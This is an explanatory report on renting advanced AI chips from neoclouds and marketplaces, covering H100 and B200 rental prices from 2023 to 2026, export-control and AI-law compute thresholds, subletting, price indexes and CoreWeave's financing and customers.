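# Renting advanced AI chips outside the largest clouds, and what it means for tracking AI compute

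## What is rented, who rents it out, and why governments count it

Renting AI chips means paying to use specialised processors that stay in their owner's data centre. The customer sends work to them over a network and pays by the hour or under a contract of months or years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes renting AI chips as more common than owning them. Export lawyers call the arrangement remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the term as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, without any transfer of the chips, software or technology to the customer.

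The amount of computing used to train an AI model roughly indicates what the model will be able to do, so several laws place duties on developers whose training exceeds a set amount. The United States also restricts who may buy the fastest chips. Officials can trace the shipment when chips are sold, but when a customer rents chips through an account with a provider, the provider may be the only outside party that knows the customer used them.

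### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic used in AI. It is also commonly called a GPU (graphics processing unit), because around 2010 to 2012 AI researchers adopted chips that had been designed for drawing images. A neural network, the type of program behind current AI systems, consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and training and running it mostly involve multiplying these tables together. An accelerator speeds this up by multiplying thousands of pairs of numbers at once.

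The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By industry convention, this counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). People measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates this figure from the chip's layout. The chip has 528 units for matrix arithmetic, each of which completes 512 multiply-accumulates per clock tick. The clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Nvidia also quotes a peak twice as high for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Real jobs run below these peaks because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The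 share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference page by ttsugriy on a personal site. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs several times more for intermediate results. Developers therefore split the model across chips. They also split the training data among groups of chips. Each group processes its own batch, calculates how the parameters should change, and shares those changes with all the other groups before the next step begins.

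That exchange happens at every step, many thousands of times in a run, so the speed of the network matters. Inside one server, H100s pass data to each other at about 900 gigabytes a second, so 140 gigabytes of corrections take a fraction of a second. Over a one-gigabit-a-second internet connection, the same transfer would take nearly 19 minutes. Links between servers in a data centre are slower than those inside a server but still far faster than the public internet. Accelerators that share such a network and can work together on one job form a cluster.

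### What the customer gets, and from whom

The smallest unit for rent is usually a virtual machine, one of several that software creates on a single physical server, with one or more accelerators attached. The provider keeps control of the server and the software that divides it. With bare metal, the customer rents the whole machine and installs and runs all the software on it, so the provider sees only how much power the machine draws, how much traffic it sends, and what the customer owes. A customer with a large job rents a cluster, which is many servers and the fast network between them, and commonly takes it as bare metal for a long term, so providers often see the least about what their largest customers are doing.

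Three kinds of company rent out AI accelerators. Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the largest shares of the overall cloud market, according to CIO Dive. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, make most of their money by renting out accelerators. CIO Dive cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group that neoclouds took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Marketplaces list and rent out accelerators owned by others, from data-centre operators with spare machines to individuals.

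One kind of seller may supply another. Nebius, a neocloud, supplies AI infrastructure to Microsoft, a hyperscaler. A customer who rents from one company may therefore be using another company's machines, and the owner of the chips may know the intermediary but not the customer.

### A frontier-class chip and a frontier-scale run

"Frontier compute" can refer to a frontier-class chip or to a frontier-scale training run, which differ greatly in size. A frontier-class chip is a single accelerator of the newest generation or close to it, and anyone who can pay the hourly price can rent one. A frontier-scale training run uses tens of thousands of these chips together for months.

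Sellers quote prices per GPU-hour, which is one accelerator rented for one hour. If a training run on H100s achieves 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. The table uses this rate to convert three amounts of training compute that appear in AI laws into GPU-hours.

| Training compute | GPU-hours | On one H100 | On 1,000 H100s | On 25,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
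| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 8 years | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 800 years | 10 months | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 8,000 years | 8 years | 4 months |

At 30% utilisation, every time in the table would be a third longer, and newer chips would shorten them all, but neither would much change who can reach each amount of compute. A single server with eight H100s performs 10^23 FLOP in about a year, so a small company or a university group could manage that. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a customer has to rent a cluster that few sellers can offer and keep it running for months.

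Sastry and colleagues illustrate the physical scale of such a cluster with an Amazon system of 20,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole system needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. These figures date from early 2024 and are best read as a floor, because the compute used for notable models had by then been doubling about every six months for over a decade. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more and joining more chips together.

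Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a large model needs perhaps a few dozen. A customer who already has the model's weights (the parameter values learned in training) can therefore run it on a modest rental. Serving millions of users, like training, takes thousands of chips.

### How the law measures chips and training runs

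Export rules have to rate a chip before anyone has trained anything on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The calculation multiplies the chip's theoretical peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. It excludes the extra speed a chip can gain when many of the numbers are zeros. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that a chip can process more numbers per second when they are shorter. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. At 16 bits it runs at half the speed, so the result is practically the same.

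The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating. It also controlled chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. The bureau added this density test because a buyer could otherwise have matched the restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones.

TPP leaves out memory, which affects how much of its peak speed a chip can use. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80 and reads it faster, but the two chips have the same TPP, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing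 Power* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

AI safety laws instead use compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a developer has legal duties. The European Union uses two. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the EU's AI Act gives the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as the sign of a general-purpose model, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission allows that some models above the threshold may not be general-purpose and some below it may be.

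The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. If a model's training compute exceeds it, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and so carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may decide that a model below the threshold does. Developers who adapt someone else's model become providers themselves only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, so these duties do not apply to most customers who rent chips for fine-tuning.

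In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act began with the same threshold and a second test, compute costs above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

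The amendment also changed who bears the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety protocol. These fall on "large frontier developers", which New York now defines by revenue rather than compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company with little revenue that used rented chips to exceed 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer under the New York law, but not a large one.

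All these thresholds apply to the developer, whether it owns or rents its chips, and they depend heavily on what the developer declares. The cloud company that supplied the chips has separate evidence of the run in its bills and capacity records, but none of these duties applies to it as the supplier.

### Why compute looked like a good place to govern AI

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for working through chips. AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and these are hard to control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and it stays in circulation after the author takes the original down. A chip exists in one place and does one customer's work at a time. The paper names four properties that make computing power easier to govern:

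- Detectability: large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big buildings with heavy power and cooling.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the last resort by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and compare their speed, memory and network links.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In the paper's figures TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of them, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

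The paper argues that these properties could let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. It acknowledges that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms lower the amount a given ability requires, and that some specialised models may be dangerous at small scale. It also warns of harm to privacy and concentrated power, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

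Renting out chips does not change how they are supplied. A neocloud's H100s come from the same designer and factories as a hyperscaler's. But Sastry and colleagues also listed cloud computing among the concentrated links in the compute supply chain, with a few large providers in control. The growth of neoclouds and marketplaces makes that part of their claim uncertain.

Outsiders can still detect rented hardware, because 25 megawatts is a large electrical load whoever the customer is. But finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on its machines. The paper acknowledges that, for outsiders to learn this, the owner would have to monitor its computers and report on them. If the chips are rented, outsiders also do not know whose work is running on them. The paper adds that training spread over many data centres, if it became practical, would make detection harder still.

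A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how many hours, but not how fully the customer used them, so it can only estimate the FLOP. It also has no record of what the customer rented elsewhere, and the legal thresholds apply to the cumulative total for one model, which may be spread over several providers. A large order may not be for training at all. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Amazon and Nvidia that running finished models accounts for 80% or more of AI computing.

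Rental raises the most doubt about excludability. The cloud company is now the party that can cut off access, and an export control that keeps a chip out of a country does not by itself stop that country's companies from using the chip elsewhere. The provider can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is, and it has little commercial reason to ask. In a 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports of Chinese companies using data centres outside China and invited cloud providers to comment on a possible duty to identify their customers.

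## The price of an H100 hour, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who can pay the hourly price can rent frontier-class chips, provided a seller has some free. The H100 is a good test of this because its renters have faced a shortage, a glut and a second shortage since 2023.

### From $8 to $1.70

During the 2023 shortage, some customers paid more than $8 an hour for an H100. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that rental prices started at about $4.70 an hour and rose as start-ups hurried to train models before their next funding round. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs AI models for paying customers.

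Many customers paid much less. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page from a semiconductor research firm, puts the average across the market at $6.62 in the second half of 2023, and one-year contracts at $2.65 to $3.30. Cheah describes harsher terms, with providers asking for $4 or more an hour on three- to five-year contracts and at least half the money in advance. Both accounts may be right, because SemiAnalysis reports only the middle half of the contract prices it collects, and the start-ups in Cheah's account were paying to get to the front of the queue.

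The table gives SemiAnalysis's price history for the H100, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite of all rentals | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
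| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Cheah gives several reasons why prices fell in 2024. Delayed shipments of H100s finally arrived. Many start-ups stopped training their own models once they could adapt good models that other companies had released for free, and the largest developers moved to their own data centres. Start-ups that had paid for years of chip time then resold what they no longer needed. By August 2024, a customer could get a few days or weeks of H100 time at auction for $1 to $2 an hour.

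Cheah advised readers not to buy H100s. Cheah calculated that an operator who had just spent $50,000 to install one would lose money over five years at a rent below $1.65 an hour, assuming that the rent gradually halved and the chip never stood idle. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, also wrote that the exuberance in the rental market had cooled. In October 2025 the one-year contract price reached a low of about $1.70.

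The price of an H100 hour then rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a stake in how people see the market. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites a lower estimate from Chinese media. Even a 20% rise is striking for a three-year-old chip whose successor was already on sale.

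### Why the older chip became more expensive

The H100's successor is Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips spread, because a Blackwell chip does the same work at a much lower cost. H100 owners would have had to cut their prices to keep customers.

That reasoning depended on customers being able to get Blackwell chips, and in early 2026 most could not. The wait for a new deployment ran into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Anyone who needed computing sooner had to look for older chips. The H100 was also still the best value for some training jobs.

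Demand had meanwhile grown as companies ran more open-weight models, which anyone can download, and people generated more images and video. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, increased it further. SemiAnalysis cites Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter.

The supply of new machines also fell short. Memory prices rose steeply, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers who already had H100s kept them. Some renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts lasting until 2028.

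SemiAnalysis bases much of this on its dealings with buyers and sellers, and it does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Later figures show that rents rose for other chips too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an October 2026 analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The analysis used data from Ornn, which publishes an index of rental prices.

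### The B200

B200s reached the rental market in September 2025, and their price fell at first. The technology investor Tunguz (2026), who also uses Ornn's data, writes that by November a B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than an H200, the version of the H100 with more memory. The price of a B200 then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April.

An index from another company, Silicon Data, shows a much smaller rise in the B200's price, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The two indexes differed by roughly a factor of two early in the year, perhaps partly because sellers were charging very different prices. Tunguz found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers more than doubled between September 2025 and April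 2026.

Prices were higher again in the autumn. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" B200 price of $9.52 but did not name the index behind it or explain how the price was calculated.

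The same report put the H200 at $6.88 and the H100 at $2.95. The two chips have the same TPP, but by these figures the H200 rents for more than twice as much. Nebius's list prices differ by only 20%, so the report's larger gap should be treated with caution. In both cases, customers are paying extra for memory.

### Contract lengths and posted prices

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract:

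- Short-term rental covers anything under three months. It includes on-demand rental, where the customer starts and stops at a posted price, and spot rental, where the provider charges less but can take the chips back.
- Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI laboratories and companies built around AI products are the typical customers.
- Long-term deals last four or five years, and large AI laboratories use them to reserve tens of thousands of chips at a time.

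Contracts of six months or more make up most of the market. Many providers offer only their leftover capacity on demand, although some, such as RunPod and Lambda, make a business of short rentals. *Agora* (2025), a paper on how to price GPU time, surveyed ten providers and found several that charged by the second. Per-second billing was mostly found in self-service offerings, at both hyperscalers and neoclouds.

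Spot rental can be much cheaper than on-demand rental. In June 2026, an H100 averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 on the spot market across Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training with spot chips. The discount is usually smaller. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks list prices at 75 providers, found that spot prices were about 46% below on-demand prices at the same provider for the group of chips that includes the H100. A customer who loses a spot machine has to restart the job elsewhere, so spot rental suits work that regularly saves its progress.

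A longer commitment usually lowers the price, though the saving may be small in a shortage. In October 2026 a provider in east China quoted 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A one-year lease elsewhere in China cost 87,000 yuan a month, about 4% more.

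Customers also pay part of the price in advance, typically 25%. Sellers asked for larger advances and longer terms in 2023 and again in 2026, because chips were scarce. For a customer with little cash, these conditions can matter more than the hourly rate.

Posted on-demand prices respond slowly to changes in demand. A provider may leave its price unchanged for months, so when demand rises, customers rent the remaining chips at the old price. The provider raises the price only when it expects the chips to stay busy at the higher rate. SemiAnalysis recorded the same on-demand range, $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, in every month from October 2025 to January 2026, and in February no on-demand H100s were left to rent. Contract prices move earlier because the two sides negotiate each contract.

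Posted prices change in large steps. Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, months after the shortage began. Tunguz estimates that spot prices move about 90 days ahead of contract prices. The estimate draws on Ornn's record of completed rentals, where prices can change from one deal to the next while the posted price stays the same. This may explain why it seems to contradict SemiAnalysis.

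### How the indexes are built

Estimates of the price of an H100 hour can come from asking buyers and sellers, collecting advertised prices, or recording completed rentals. Each method covers a different part of the market.

SemiAnalysis builds its one-year contract index from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It takes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the result against transactions, including a few that it arranges itself. The survey captures unadvertised private deals, but outsiders cannot check the answers.

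SemiAnalysis's composite index combines survey results with prices collected every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces. The firm takes one price per provider and gives hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible jumps, keeps using a source's old prices for a time after the source stops supplying data, and blends in each new survey result gradually. These steps keep errors out, but they also smooth the index. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 an hour despite a shortage, while the firm's contract index rose almost 40%.

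Indexes based on advertised prices are easier to reproduce. In July 2026 CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) set out a draft method, which the company had not yet approved, for an hourly index of on-demand H100 prices:

1. Collect the prices of 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, leaving out hyperscalers, and convert each to the price of one chip for one hour.
2. Remove duplicate listings of the same machine and any price more than 24 hours old. From marketplaces, use only machines that the marketplace has verified.
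3. Work out each provider's average. Exclude a provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted price, or differs by more than 60% from the median of the group.
4. Give every remaining listing equal weight, but limit any one provider to 25% of the total.
5. Publish the weighted average, or repeat the previous value if fewer than five providers remain.

Sarı's index instead takes each provider's median price for the month and then the median across providers, so a company with ten machines counts as much as one with ten thousand. It leaves out negotiated contracts, which make up most of the market by value.

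Both methods count an advertised price whether or not the chip is available to rent. Some listings may also be missing from the data. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) tests how gaps in the listings of one marketplace, Vast.ai, affect such benchmarks. The paper notes that none of its sources provides the true prices of unrecorded offers.

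Ornn says it uses only completed transactions to calculate its prices (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). This excludes stale advertisements, but a few unusual deals can move the price. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned guide to such indexes, describes Ornn's H100 price jumping to about $3.20 and falling back to $2.63 by late May 2026. Silicon Data's index rose steadily to $2.64 over the same period.

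The indexes still differed in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74, with 36 advertised prices, whose median was $3.53. The table lists the latest figures, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Measure | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | 16 October | 2.74 | – |
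| "Implied" price (EconoTimes) | 28 November | 2.95 | 9.52 |
| Median reserved listing (Sarı) | 2 November | 3.26 | – |
| Median on-demand listing (Sarı) | early November | 3.92 | 7.99 |
| Nebius on-demand price (Asianet Newsable) | from 1 October | 4.50 | 8.50 |

An H100 hour cost between $2.70 and $4.50 at most sellers outside the hyperscalers, and a B200 hour cost about two to three times as much. The H100 price was well above its 2025 low on every measure and well below its 2023 peak.

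Financial exchanges plan to let companies hedge against these swings. CME Group (2026) announced that futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes would launch on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price changes the contract's value by $7.30 (CME Group, *The new currency for the AI economy*). The contracts pay out in cash, so they could protect a customer against a higher bill but would not provide any chips.

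### Marketplaces and subletting

On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the owner of an idle machine lists it with the type and number of its chips, and the marketplace may verify it. Some marketplaces charge a fixed rate, others hold an auction, and others let owners set their own prices, according to Cheah. A renter picks a machine and pays for the time, and the machine drops off the list of available machines until the rental ends.

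*Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) recorded the availability and prices of A100s on Vast.ai every 30 minutes for ten days. The number available rose and fell throughout, and the median machine cost about 60% as much as those near the top of the price range. A flexible renter could save a lot, but one who needed many suitable chips in one region might not find them.

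These marketplaces match renters with machines by price and hardware. A marketplace can complete a rental once the owner supplies a working machine and the renter pays. It does not need to know who the renter is or what the job does, so it checks identity only if it chooses to or the law requires it. Providers tend to know more about who their contract customers are than about people who rent by the hour, because they negotiate contracts with named companies and often take a large advance payment.

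Subletting weakens that knowledge. Cheah describes how it spread in 2024, when start-ups with prepaid contracts finished or abandoned training and were left with partly idle clusters of 64 to 512 chips. Any rent was better than none because they had already spent the money, so they undercut the main providers through services such as RunPod, SF Compute and Vast.ai. In 2026 chips were scarce, which gave tenants a different reason to sublet. SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up their clusters and renting out the parts.

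Each sublet adds a party between the chip and its user. Suppose a neocloud leases 512 H100s to a start-up, which lists 64 of them on a marketplace, where a university rents them. The neocloud's contract and bills list only the start-up. The marketplace has an account for the university but may not know about the neocloud. If an official asked the neocloud who was using those 64 chips, it would honestly but wrongly name the start-up.

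Brokers can lengthen the chain further. In its draft, CF Benchmarks gets prices for 13 of its 15 providers through a single intermediary, Shadeform. This makes price data easier to collect, and it suggests that a few intermediaries could also hold useful records of who rents from many small providers.

### Who could get chips in 2026

SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Customers kept the machines they had secured, even as prices rose. SemiAnalysis also looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a cluster of eight servers. Half of the providers it asked had none available, and most said that no contracts for chips of that generation were about to end.

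At the March contract price, 64 H100s cost about $108,000 a month. A small company or a well-funded university group could afford that, but would have had trouble finding the chips. At 40% utilisation, 64 H100s could complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, in about six and a half weeks.

Large AI laboratories did best. They renewed their existing clusters and competed for shorter contracts while they waited for new clusters. Neoclouds could choose among customers, and favoured those who would pay more in advance, sign for longer or start on a date that suited the neocloud. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Customers without a contract competed for whatever remained, and some were trying to rent B200s on Amazon's spot market at $14 an hour, even though Amazon could take the machines back.

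In China, where US export controls restrict the supply of these chips, customers who offered high rents also sometimes failed to get them. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who in early September offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months and still found none. The highest monthly rent in the region's index was 87,000 yuan.

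Renting a single chip has been easier. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI system for searching scientific documents, gives prices for September 2026. RunPod advertised single H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 an hour, and Microsoft charged $6.98. Amazon's smallest H100 machine had eight chips and cost $55.04 an hour. The research group paid none of these prices because it used a single H100 on a publicly funded research cloud.

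A chip with an advertised price may not be available to rent. When Sarı checked listings on 5 November, 30% of H100 listings were confirmed as available, compared with 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. The true shares could be higher because some listings' stock was unknown. Still, H100s were available again in November, after months in which SemiAnalysis had found none on demand.

Prices for the newest chips had also begun to slip. In late November The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that the price of renting a B300 had fallen from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour since the end of October, though it was still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive attributed the fall to new US restrictions on renting to Chinese companies, which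 had left Asian data centres with spare chips they were trying to rent to Americans.

This had not made older chips cheaper. In the last week of November, the H100's implied price rose 2.1% and the H200's rose 14.7%, according to EconoTimes. These figures also don't show whether a newcomer could again rent 64 linked H100s, since 64 available chips scattered among different owners cannot work as a single cluster.

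## CoreWeave and the specialist clouds: how far capacity has spread

A customer who can't get chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google has many other companies to try. Sarı's index alone covers 75 providers. But the number of providers doesn't show how much computing capacity each one has, or how much of it a larger company has already reserved.

CoreWeave, an American neocloud founded in 2017, is the best-documented case. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since March 2025, so it has to publish its debts and how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Its revenue was $16 million in 2022 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave (2026) reported $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. By then, its data centres had more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power, twice as much as at the start of the year and enough for several dozen clusters like Amazon's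 20,000-H100 system.

### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, mostly in servers that other companies assemble, and installs them in data centres, many of which it leases. It spends far more on this than it receives from customers in the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $14.5 billion, about four times its revenue, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026).

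Loans cover much of the difference. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an unofficial guide that reproduces long extracts from the company's annual report for 2025, explains how they work:

1. A customer reserves computing capacity, usually for one to six years, and agrees to pay whether or not it uses the chips. It often pays part of the price in advance.
2. CoreWeave sets up a separate subsidiary to own the servers and collect the customer's payments.
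3. Lenders commit a loan, and the subsidiary draws on it as it buys servers. The cost of the servers limits how much it can borrow.
4. The customer's payments go first to running costs and the loan. CoreWeave can use only what is left.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take over the subsidiary and its assets. CoreWeave also guarantees the debt.

The lenders therefore rely on the customer's promise to pay as well as the resale value of the chips. CoreWeave paid an effective rate of 15% on its first loan of this kind, in 2023. In March 2026 it borrowed at about 5.9% through an $8.5 billion facility with an investment-grade credit rating.

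This way of borrowing gives a neocloud a reason to prefer large customers on long contracts, because lenders can count on their payments for years. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first designed for shorter contracts. If lenders offer more loans like this, smaller customers may find it easier to get chips.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows". This order holds less for buildings and electricity than for chips. In its annual report, CoreWeave said it expected to commit to long-term power supplies for new data centres before it had customers for them.

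CoreWeave's debt rose from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. In the third quarter, it paid more in interest than it earned from operations, and it lost $709 million. CNA reports that CoreWeave's share price fell by more than 40% in the month before the results, as investors worried about heavy borrowing at rising interest rates. A loss of confidence among lenders would probably slow the neoclouds more than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can pay for chips out of the profits of their other businesses.

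The business also depends on how long the chips stay useful. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years in its accounts, while Nebius uses four. For an H100 that cost $50,000 to install, the yearly charge would be about $8,300 at CoreWeave and $12,500 at Nebius. If the first contract ends after four years, CoreWeave needs someone else to rent the chip for the last two. High H100 rents in 2026 are encouraging for CoreWeave, but they don't show what today's chips will earn in 2030.

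### Who rents from CoreWeave

CoreWeave depended heavily on Microsoft until 2025. The table shows the share of revenue from its largest customer and the payments this share implies.

| Period | CoreWeave's revenue | Largest customer's share | Implied payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | 35% | $80 million |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 62% | $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | 67% | $3.4 billion |
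| January–March 2026 | $2.1 billion | 45% | $0.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $3.7 billion | 30% | $1.1 billion |

CoreWeave names Microsoft as its largest customer for the three full years. For early 2026, CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, identifies customers only by letter. "Customer A" is almost certainly Microsoft, because it owed 68% of unpaid bills at the end of 2025, the same share that the annual report gives for Microsoft. The third-quarter share comes from *Customer Concentration, Explained* by Sean (2026), who warns readers not to treat the letter in a filing as the buyer's name.

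If Microsoft was still the largest customer in the third quarter, it was paying more than in 2025, and its share fell only because other customers' payments grew faster. Much of the growth comes from companies similar to Microsoft. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, and received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares alongside the contract. OpenAI later committed up to $6.5 billion through May 2031 in a separate agreement, and Meta committed up to $14.2 billion through December 2031. CNA also lists Anthropic as a customer.

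At the March 2026 contract price, $11.9 billion would rent about 115,000 H100s continuously for five years. That is more than four times the 25,000 H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in four months. OpenAI will not rent only H100s, so the actual number of chips will differ.

CoreWeave also serves smaller organisations, such as the design-software company Canva and the newsletter platform Substack. Few of its customers rent by the hour. Customers with committed contracts brought in 88% of revenue in 2023 and 98% in the first quarter of 2026. In August 2026 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). By the end of September customers had committed to future payments of about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times CoreWeave's expected revenue for 2026.

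Nebius also rents out chips on demand at posted prices, but its largest customer accounted for 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, a slightly higher share than at CoreWeave. An advertised hourly price is therefore weak evidence of who uses most of a neocloud's chips.

### How much computing the neoclouds own

Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue in 2025 at more than $25 billion. CoreWeave accounted for about a fifth of that. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* estimates perhaps a dozen significant neoclouds, far fewer than the 75 providers in Sarı's index.

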